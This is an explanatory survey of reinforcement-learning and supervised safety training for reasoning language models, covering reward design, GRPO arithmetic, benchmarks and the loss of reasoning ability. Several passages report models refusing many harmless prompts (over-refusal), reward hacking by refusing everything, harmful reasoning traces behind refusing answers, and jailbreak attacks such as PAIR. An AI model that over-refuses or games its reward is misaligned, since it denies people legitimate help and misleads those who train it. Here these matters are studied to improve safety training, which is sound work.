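# Reinforcement learning for the safety of reasoning language models: reward design, training stability and retained reasoning ability

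## Reasoning models, safety training and how reward feedback works

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made these models well known. The chain of thought helps with mathematics, programming and logic because the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before answering. However, many reasoning models comply with harmful requests more readily than ordinary chat models of the same size.

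Developers have two main ways of correcting this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning requires the developer to decide what to reward and to keep the training from breaking down. With either method, it is also uncertain how much mathematical and logical ability the model will retain.

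### The reasoning trace and the answer

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model as one that takes a prompt and returns a record of intermediate thoughts and an answer. Users of older chat models could get something similar by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, but a reasoning model does it unprompted. The two hardly differ in structure, because developers usually make a reasoning model by training a finished chat model further. Whatever caution the chat model had must therefore survive another round of training.

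Some newer models work both ways, and the user switches the thinking on or off. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), a study of such models that read images as well as text, gives a notation that also suits text-only models. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning trace (the chain of thought) and $a$ for the final answer. The full response $y$ is then

$$y = \begin{cases}(z, a) & \text{thinking on}\\ a & \text{thinking off.}\end{cases}$$

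The trace and the answer can differ in how safe they are. A model may work out the steps of a dangerous procedure in its trace and then refuse in its answer. This may be tolerable for a company that shows users only the answer, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also read the trace. Developers therefore choose between an answer-only reward, which ignores the trace, and a trace reward, which depends on what the trace contains.

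It is unclear how much the reasoning trace contributes to the decision to refuse. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), the decision is often already present early in the reasoning, so much of the later deliberation would be justification after the fact. The paper also suggests that current defences may mostly make models refuse more, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

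### What "safety" means in these studies

In AI research, "safety" covers many problems, including deception by the model and loss of human control. Most experiments on safety training for reasoning models focus on whether the model complies with harmful requests. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) explicitly limit *Beyond SFT* to this problem because they consider it the most common and practically relevant failure.

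Declining harmful requests is only half of the target. The model should also answer harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Refusing these is over-refusal. *One Model, Two Modes* measures the two halves separately:

- the attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer;
- the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that get a refusal.

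Attack success rate and over-refusal rate should both be low. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100 per cent, so a safety score based only on harmful prompts cannot distinguish it from a careful model.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for responses to harmful prompts: the reasoning trace should identify the malicious intent, both the trace and the answer should be free of harmful content, and the two should agree. A model that refuses every harmful request in its answers could still fail all three.

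### Why reasoning models need separate treatment

Jia and colleagues measured the size of the problem in two comparisons using AttaQ, a collection of hostile questions in seven categories of harm. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer output.

One comparison used two models with the same architecture and about 7 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model from Alibaba. The reasoning model scored 0.35 on deception and 0.37 on harmful information, while the chat model scored 0.91 and 0.90. Even on explicit content, one of its better categories, the reasoning model scored only 0.52, compared with 0.89 for the chat model.

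This large gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models were trained differently and the chat model may have had more practice at refusing. The other comparison avoids this problem because Qwen3-8B can run with thinking on or off using the same parameters. It scored 0.90 on deception with thinking off and 0.71 with thinking on. Writing out a chain of thought seems to make this model less safe, but the drop of 0.19 is much smaller than the gap of 0.56 between the two models in the first comparison. Differences in training probably account for a good part of that larger gap.

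The scores come from a reward model, a separate network that rates text, and Jia and colleagues rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.35 therefore does not mean that the tested model refused 35 per cent of the questions. Jia and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek model's whole responses, including the reasoning trace, scored as markedly less safe than its final answers alone. They interpret this to mean that the harm enters during the reasoning. That is plausible, but the reward model might also give long, untidy traces lower scores for reasons that have little to do with harm.

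Safety training methods developed for chat models do not automatically carry over to reasoning models. Training based only on the final answer may leave a harmful reasoning trace in place. Changing the trace through training can reduce the model's reasoning ability, because the model uses that text to solve problems. This loss is known as the safety tax.

### What imitation and reward each teach

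It helps to treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

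while reinforcement learning raises the objective

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $R$ is the reward.

The important difference is that the supervised loss takes $y$ from a dataset, usually written by people or by a stronger model, while the reinforcement-learning objective uses a $y$ sampled from the model being trained. Responses sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and each one is called a rollout.

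Supervised examples also give more detailed feedback than rewards. A supervised example of a thousand tokens gives a correction at every position. It specifies the exact wording, including wording that has nothing to do with safety, but it doesn't show which of the model's own habits are bad. A reward is often a single number for the entire response. It leaves the wording open and has to be spread over a thousand tokens with no indication of which ones mattered, but it evaluates text the model itself wrote.

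*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the algorithms below, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. An update sums the directions that would make a response's tokens more likely, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, so training can also make a response less likely.

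The same work includes a small test that changes only the data source. One version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned from correct solutions written by its starting version, while another learned from correct solutions it wrote during training. Both used the same rule for the weights. They did about equally well at first, but the version with fresh solutions did better later, once the model had moved away from its starting point.

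### Where the reward comes from

In mathematics, a short program can compare the model's answer with the known solution. The result is a verifiable reward, which Wang and colleagues define as the output of a simple deterministic function, usually right or wrong. Such rewards are rarely available for safety, because no short program can decide whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous.

One substitute is a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses in which one is preferred over the other, and train a network to give the preferred response a higher score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard form. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the modelled probability of the preference is

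$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}.$$

Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so a raw score has no meaning by itself.

Another substitute is to have a strong language model grade each response against written criteria. Sun and colleagues do this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and call the result a verifiable reward, although it would not meet the stricter definition.

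Any of these can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The obvious case in safety training is when refusals are rewarded and all the training prompts are harmful, so a model can earn the maximum reward by refusing everything.

### REINFORCE: make rewarded responses more likely

Training works by calculating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters. For the supervised loss this is direct. For the reward it is awkward, because the reward comes from a grader or a program applied to finished text, and there is no smooth path from the score back to the parameters. REINFORCE, a much older method from reinforcement learning, gets round this with a short piece of algebra. For one prompt,

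$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the thing itself divided by the thing. The sum now has the form of an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

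The trainer samples some rollouts and, for each one, finds the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that rollout more likely. It multiplies each direction by the rollout's reward and averages the results. This method doesn't require knowing how the reward depends on the text.

Used like this the method is noisy. Suppose two rollouts score 10 and 11. Both numbers are positive, so the update pushes up both responses, and the slight preference for the better one is easily lost. Subtracting a baseline $b$ helps:

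$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

With a baseline of 10.5, the better rollout gets +0.5 and the worse one gets −0.5. The advantage, $R - b$, measures how much better a rollout did than expected. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the term with $b$ averages to zero.

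In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested this simple method on language models. They compared each rollout's reward with a better baseline, the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Plain policy-gradient training beat PPO, the more complex method that was standard at the time, by between 3.2 and 20.3 per cent in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that large, erratic updates are less of a danger here than in reinforcement learning from scratch, because a language model has already had extensive training and puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens.

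### PPO: limit each step

Sampling long responses is expensive, and it is tempting to use each batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update, however, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that repeated updates on the same data often lead to destructively large changes. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since sampling:

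$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

Here $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the current policy gives the token at position $t$, and $p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})$ is its probability under $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the policy that wrote the rollout. A ratio of 1 means no change. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

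where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or 0.08 if it is negative. The minimum in the formula makes this limit one-sided, so if an update lowers the probability of a token with a positive advantage, say to 0.05, the clipping does not apply and later updates can fully correct the mistake.

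Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of limiting updates on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit, which is worse than random, and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2.

Language models may need clipping less than simulated robots do. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping was active less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. But those experiments trained chat models on human preferences, and they do not show whether the same holds for long reasoning traces or for many updates on each batch.

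### The KL penalty: stay near the starting model

Clipping limits the size of one step, but a thousand small steps can still take the model a long way. Reward models are also imperfect, and the further the policy moves from the text they were trained on, the less their scores mean. Trainers therefore often add a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It charges the policy for departing from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

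$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy has raised this to 0.8, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.47, and with $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty for that token is about 0.019. The penalties add up over the whole response.

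The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning, then built a reward model from human preferences, and then applied PPO with a KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial in this setting because the model's text becomes less coherent without it.

Many developers who train models for reasoning now switch the penalty off entirely, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made training collapse when reward arrived only at the end of a task, with errors rising over time. That experiment trained models from scratch and penalised distance from the policy that had produced the latest rollouts, so it is more relevant to stability than to preserving what a model already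 knows.

In safety training, if the reference is the original reasoning model, the penalty discourages changes to both its way of solving problems and its unsafe behaviour. A single value of $\beta$ therefore has to be large enough to preserve the model's problem solving and small enough to let its unsafe behaviour change.

### GRPO: compare rollouts for the same prompt

PPO normally gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward from a partly written response. This network is often about as large as the policy itself. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token and the value model must make a prediction at every one. *DeepSeekMath* removes it. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$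 is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The full objective keeps PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathcal{J}_1+\dots+\mathcal{J}_G}{G}\right], \qquad \mathcal{J}_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{i,t}\big).$$

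Here $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of rollout $i$, with $\rho_{i,t}$ as the ratio and $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage, and $|y_i|$ is the length of the rollout in tokens. Dividing by it means that a short refusal and a long trace count equally as whole responses, and that each token of the short one carries more weight. The penalty now stands outside the reward, and GRPO estimates it for each token as

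$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

The estimate is zero when the policy and the reference give a token the same probability, and positive otherwise. For the token whose probability went from 0.5 to 0.8, $u$ is 0.625 and the estimate is about 0.095.

The original experiment sampled 64 rollouts per question with $\beta = 0.04$. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on competition problems. Safety training can use quite different settings. Sun and colleagues use 4 rollouts per prompt and $\beta = 0.001$ for their smaller models.

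In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the answer that the model gave most often across many attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt would be right. The training seems to have made the model give good answers it could already produce more often, and to have added little that was new. If safety training works the same way, GRPO can reinforce refusals only if the model already refuses some of the time.

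### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request and the model writes eight rollouts. A grader finds six of them safe (reward 1) and two unsafe (reward 0). The average reward is $6/8 = 0.75$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6\,(1-0.75)^2 + 2\,(0-0.75)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

The advantages follow:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1-0.75}{0.433} \approx +0.58, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{0-0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73.$$

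The update raises the probability of every token in the six safe rollouts and lowers it for every token in the two unsafe ones. Each unsafe rollout has three times the weight of each safe one (1.73 versus 0.58), so the six safe rollouts and the two unsafe ones have the same total weight, about 3.46.

Training penalizes each failure more strongly when failures are rarer within a group. If seven rollouts had been safe and one unsafe, the advantage would have been +0.38 for each safe rollout and −2.65 for the unsafe one.

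Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this means for the update as a whole. With rewards of 0 or 1 and $k$ successes among $G$ rollouts, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

and, leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the update equals $\sigma$ multiplied by the difference between the average direction of the successful rollouts and the average direction of the failed ones. For six out of eight this multiplier is 0.433. It is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly, and it falls to zero when all eight rollouts get the same reward, so that such a group gives no training signal at all.

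They also show that subtracting the group average is nearly the same as using the baseline of Ahmadian and colleagues. In the example, a safe rollout has seven companions, five of them safe, so their average reward is 0.714 and the rollout's advantage is 0.286. Multiplying that advantage by 7/8 gives 0.25, which is the rollout's reward minus the group average. GRPO differs because it also divides by the standard deviation, a step that the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out. In this example, Dr. GRPO's advantages would be +0.25 for safe rollouts and −0.75 for unsafe ones.

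If the grader in this example scored only the answers, a rollout whose trace spells out a dangerous method but whose answer is a refusal would count as one of the six safe ones, and every token of that trace would receive +0.58.

Repeated updates of this kind usually make the model more certain of what to write next. Researchers follow this through token entropy, which for a next-token distribution with probabilities $p_j$ is

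$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has probability 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Entropy is high where a chain of thought could go several ways, which is useful in a hard mathematics problem but perhaps less desirable when the model is responding to a harmful request.

### The benchmarks

A few test sets recur throughout this research. Some of the safety sets include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The sizes for StrongReject, WildJailbreak and XSTest come from Sun and colleagues.

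| Benchmark | What it contains | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| AttaQ | Hostile questions in seven categories of harm | Safety rating from a reward model, 0 to 1 |
| AIR-Bench | Prompts covering 314 specific risks, based on regulations and policies | Share of harmful prompts refused |
| StrongReject | 313 requests that violate usage policies, with or without a jailbreak | Resistance to harmful requests |
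| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks written by language models; 250 in the test by Sun and colleagues | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| XSTest | 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless | Refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts |
| OR-Bench | Prompts that sound harmful and are not | Over-refusal |
| AIME | Problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition | Share of correct answers |
| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems | Share of correct answers |
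| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web | Share of correct answers |
| GSM8K | Word problems in primary-school arithmetic | Share of correct answers |

AIME, which researchers often use to show that safety training did no damage, is too small to measure slight changes in ability reliably. The 2024 edition has 30 problems, so each problem solved in a single run adds 3.3 percentage points. Sun and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 56.67 per cent before safety training and 53.33 per cent after GRPO with a single safety reward, which is a drop from 17 problems to 16. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error from having only 30 of them is roughly 9 points. Averaging over many runs reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the error from having so few problems. On MATH-500, each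 problem accounts for 0.2 points, so small differences deserve somewhat more trust.

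## What supervised safety training costs in reasoning

The phrase "safety tax" comes from work on supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to copy refusals and measured large losses in mathematics and science. With later supervised methods, models lose only a point or two on average, but most of these methods make models refuse more harmless requests.

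### The original experiment

Huang and colleagues use a simplified two-stage account of how developers produce a reasoning model. Developers first train an ordinary chat model to reason, using worked problems, and then train the resulting model to refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage by downloading finished reasoning models. The main one was s1.1-32B, which its developers built from Alibaba's chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct.

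For the second stage they compared two sets of 1,000 harmful prompts with responses. They built the first, DirectRefusal, in which every reasoning trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. The second is a sample from SafeChain, whose reasoning traces are long and vary by prompt. To build SafeChain, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 50,000 prompts, half of them harmless, to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and sampled five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five responses, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples.

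Huang and colleagues updated all the model's parameters in five passes over the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $5\times10^{-5}$. They then used a classifier to count how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model (Qwen-32B-Instruct) | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
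| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removed almost all harmful answers. It also lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points from its level before safety training, which is the baseline Sun and colleagues use to define the tax. This drop exceeded the whole gain from reasoning training, so the final model reasoned worse than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model.

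SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME is only three problems and could be chance, whereas DirectRefusal's loss on MATH-500 is 214 problems.

One test question asks for "the f word in Spanish". Before safety training, the reasoning model worked through several candidates and found the right one. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but wrongly concluded that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with f. After DirectRefusal training, it wrote its one-line trace and declined.

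Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's by only 1.0. Since a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain traces, they guessed that training on familiar text does less damage. However, harmful answers from the DeepSeek model fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent, so SafeChain may just have changed this model less.

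### Why a one-line refusal may do more damage

Supervised training teaches the model the length of a trace as well as its wording. DirectRefusal trains the model on the same one-sentence trace 5,000 times over five passes. Lowering the loss makes both this sentence and an early end to the trace more likely. The dataset contains no harmless problems with full traces, so the loss does not penalize stopping early on a mathematics problem as well. Training on long traces that discuss the request should change the model less, because they are closer to what it already writes.

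Jiang and colleagues had found something similar. They trained two DeepSeek models on the SafeChain prompts, using either the long DeepSeek responses or ordinary short answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.3 to 14.5 per cent with the short answers but scored 39.6 with the long ones. The short answers made it much safer, though, with 95.2 per cent safe responses on StrongReject against 53.4. The two sets of answers differ in source as well as length, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, both versions of the model improved by more than 20 points.

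A more detailed comparison suggests that short reasoning in the training responses is fine and that leaving it out is the problem. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (ACL 2026), Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on different kinds of safe response. Each training set had 1,000 responses to harmful questions inside jailbreak templates, plus 100 harmless prompts with full DeepSeek-R1 responses. The scores below are percentages averaged over the four models. The reasoning score combines MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

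| Safety examples | Average length in tokens | Reasoning | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | 64.8 | 58.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special instructions | 566 | 64.0 | 40.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to look for risks | 435 | 65.1 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse at once | 397 | 62.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 155 | 63.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
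| GPT-4o, checklist of harm categories | 176 | 64.1 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Empty trace and a fixed refusal | 17 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 4.8 |

Training on short traces lowered reasoning scores by about one point, while training on empty traces lowered them by almost nine. The effect of empty traces also varied widely across models and tasks. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9 to 25.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench but barely changed in mathematics, while the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 per cent on MATH-500 but improved slightly at programming. The 7-billion-parameter model lost no reasoning ability, but it did not become safer. DirectRefusal, which uses the same single sentence for every prompt, is closer to the empty traces than to the short ones.

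### Writing better examples

The newer datasets all contain traces that examine the request before refusing it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often mentions the danger of a request in its trace and then complies anyway. They therefore instructed it to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and discarded any response without an explicit refusal. They then trained DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models on the resulting 15,000 examples, 10,000 for plain harmful requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.

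To build STAR-1, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each request, given the written policy for its category. GPT-4o graded every response from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 responses scored 10 on all three. Wang, Tu and colleagues cut these to 1,000, removing examples from the largest sources and categories first.

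The filtering seems to matter. In tests on two models, training on 1,000 examples with middling grades gave safety scores 11.9 points lower than training on the 1,000 best. The reasoning traces matter too, and more for small models. When Wang, Tu and colleagues trained on the answers alone, the safety score fell from 90.3 to 54.1 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 94.6 to 89.5 per cent for one with 8 billion.

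Zhang, Loye and colleagues explain why a safety filter alone may be too weak. They collected DeepSeek-R1's ordinary responses and kept those that a classifier labelled safe. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on these responses reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the jailbreak, only from 66 to 54 per cent. In many of the "safe" traces, the model rejected the core request but then considered playing along with its framing, for example by writing the refusal in the voice of a character specified in the jailbreak. Such wavering appeared in 33 per cent of the traces before filtering and 66 per cent after. Removing the other risky patterns made no difference to the attack's success rate, but removing the wavering as well reduced it from 45 to 21 per cent.

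Deleting every risky trace would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data, so the researchers instead changed DeepSeek-R1's instructions, telling it to refuse immediately without looking for other ways to help. PAIR attacks succeeded 13 per cent of the time across the four models after training on these responses, compared with 63 per cent after training on the ordinary ones.

AltTrain goes further and prescribes the order of the reasoning. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models recognise harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, about as well as chat models do. They blame the habit of going straight from understanding a problem to solving it. Their training examples insert a judgement between the two:

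1. The trace opens with the first sentence of DeepSeek-R1's own trace, which usually restates the request.
2. GPT-4o supplies one sentence that begins "I think this instruction is harmful because" or "I think this instruction is not harmful because".
3. If the request is harmful, a fixed sentence ends the trace. If it is harmless, the rest of DeepSeek-R1's trace and its answer follow.

The dataset has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, drawn at random from SafeChain. The harmful examples have no final answer, and the average example is only 167 tokens long.

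In and colleagues tested the design by leaving out one step at a time. Without the judgement, harmful compliance on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 14.3 to 31.5 per cent. The evidence for including the opening sentence is weaker. They included it to keep the trace close to what the model would normally generate. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points of reasoning, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained a point and both models became safer.

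### How much reasoning survives

Across five DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses by an average of 40.0 points and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.1. The 32-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score rose by 1.3 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell by 3.0, with drops of 4.6 on GPQA and 5.5 on HumanEval.

AltTrain raised scores by an average of 0.2 points across the same five models, on a somewhat different set of tests. The 7-billion-parameter model again did worst, losing 3.1 points. Harmful compliance fell from 82.2 to 14.3 per cent for that model and from 82.5 to 3.7 per cent for the largest.

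Four of the five RealSafe-R1 models scored slightly lower on reasoning after safety training. Their averages across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while the fifth model's rose by 1.2. Programming scores fell at every model size. The paper's own averages rise for four of the five models because they also include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and which improved by 3 to 8 points. The losses are small, but the paper's subtitle, "without compromising reasoning capability", slightly overstates the result.

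Zhang, Loye and colleagues also describe reasoning as largely unaffected by training on their strictest DeepSeek-R1 examples, but this is true of only two of their four models. Qwen3-14B lost 3.4 points and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 5.3. A study by In and colleagues, which used the same published examples for training, also found a loss of reasoning.

### Refusals of harmless requests

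The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model refused 88.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 8.4 per cent before safety training. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 18.8 per cent, up from 4.8 per cent. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase slight, but that description does not fit the smaller models. They suggest that refusals may have risen because the training data lacked harmless requests.

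Experiments with AltTrain support this. In and colleagues changed the number of harmless prompts among the 1,000 and measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Harmless prompts in training | Over-refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4 | 2.3 | 69.8 |
| 50 | 51.6 | 11.2 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 14.3 | 69.5 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 73.4 | 68.0 |

With 500 harmless prompts, most of the safety gain disappeared. The harmless examples may have dominated the training because they contain full traces and are much longer. A larger dataset of 3,000 examples worked better, reducing over-refusal to 2.4 per cent while harmful compliance stayed at 10.4 per cent.

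Reasoning scores hardly change. After safety training, a model can refuse five out of six harmless prompts that sound dangerous and still solve as many mathematics problems as before, because those problems do not sound dangerous. A low safety tax, meaning a small loss of reasoning ability, is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried a similar remedy for STAR-1. GPT-4o rewrote its harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. Adding 915 of these examples reduced over-refusal from 31.1 to 21.9 per cent, averaged over two models, but also lowered the safety score from 94.0 to 90.3.

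Zhang, Loye and colleagues report a much lower rate, 6.7 per cent for their 7-billion-parameter model, against 34.0 for STAR-1 and 36.0 for RealSafe-R1 in the same test. But their 100 harmless training prompts came from XSTest, and they tested on the other 150. The comparison therefore favours their model, which was trained on prompts in the same style as the test.

### Supervised training or unsuitable data?

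The small losses from STAR-1, RealSafe-R1 and AltTrain show that supervised training does not have to lower reasoning scores by 30 points. The cause of the large loss in the original experiment is less clear.

One possible cause of the loss in reasoning is a mismatch between the training text and the model's own way of writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their group includes *Safety Tax*'s first author. They asked the model to rephrase each safety trace and answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original text where the rephrasing was too long or turned into commentary on the task. R1-ACT, in the table, is an earlier dataset by In and colleagues, structured similarly to AltTrain.

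| Training data | Reasoning, original text (%) | Reasoning, rephrased text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 57.8 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |

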